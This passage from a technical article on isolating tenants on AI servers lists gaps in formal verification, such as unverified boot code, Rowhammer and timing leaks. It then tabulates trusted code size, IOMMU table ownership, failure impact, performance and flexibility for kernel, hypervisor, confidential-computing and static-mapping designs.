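- **Start-up.** Li and colleagues assume that the system begins in a safe state. The seL4 proofs omit about 1,200 lines of boot code.
- **Physical faults.** Rowhammer can change a page table without any program writing to it.

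Direct traffic between devices, leaks through timing and a driver's mistakes in handling device data also fall outside these proofs.

Designers can narrow some of these gaps by extending the hardware model, publishing more of their registers and locking settings before untrusted software runs. Proofs do not replace testing, because a negative test on the real machine can reveal where the model is wrong.

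### Comparing the designs

The performance comparison is a judgement based on how each design works, because nobody has measured all four on the same AI server. The locked design is assumed to use simple fixed tables or range checks.

| | Ordinary kernel | Small hypervisor | Confidential computing firmware | Locked static mapping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted code | Up to 20 million lines in the case of Linux | About 4,000 to 12,000 lines in the examples here, plus any vendor modules | The processor's security firmware, plus the tenant's own kernel and driver | Boot code and whatever enforces the lock |
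| Writer of the tables | The IOMMU driver, though any kernel code could change them | The hypervisor, often at the kernel's request | The RMM on Arm, the TDX module on Intel, apparently the hypervisor on AMD | Boot code, once |
| Effect of one error | Can expose the host and every tenant | Can expose every tenant, but fewer errors are likely | Can expose every confidential virtual machine on the server | A wrong mapping lasts until restart, and a broken lock can expose everything |
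| Performance | Ordinary translation and flushing costs | Extra work whenever mappings change, little for stable buffers | Slow transfers with encrypted copies, faster with direct attachment | No mapping changes or flushes, and no table walks with range checks, but possibly extra copying |
| Flexibility for changing AI workloads | High | High in principle, limited by the features the hypervisor supports | Moderate, since devices need approval and some direct paths may not work | Low, because changing a boundary requires a restart |
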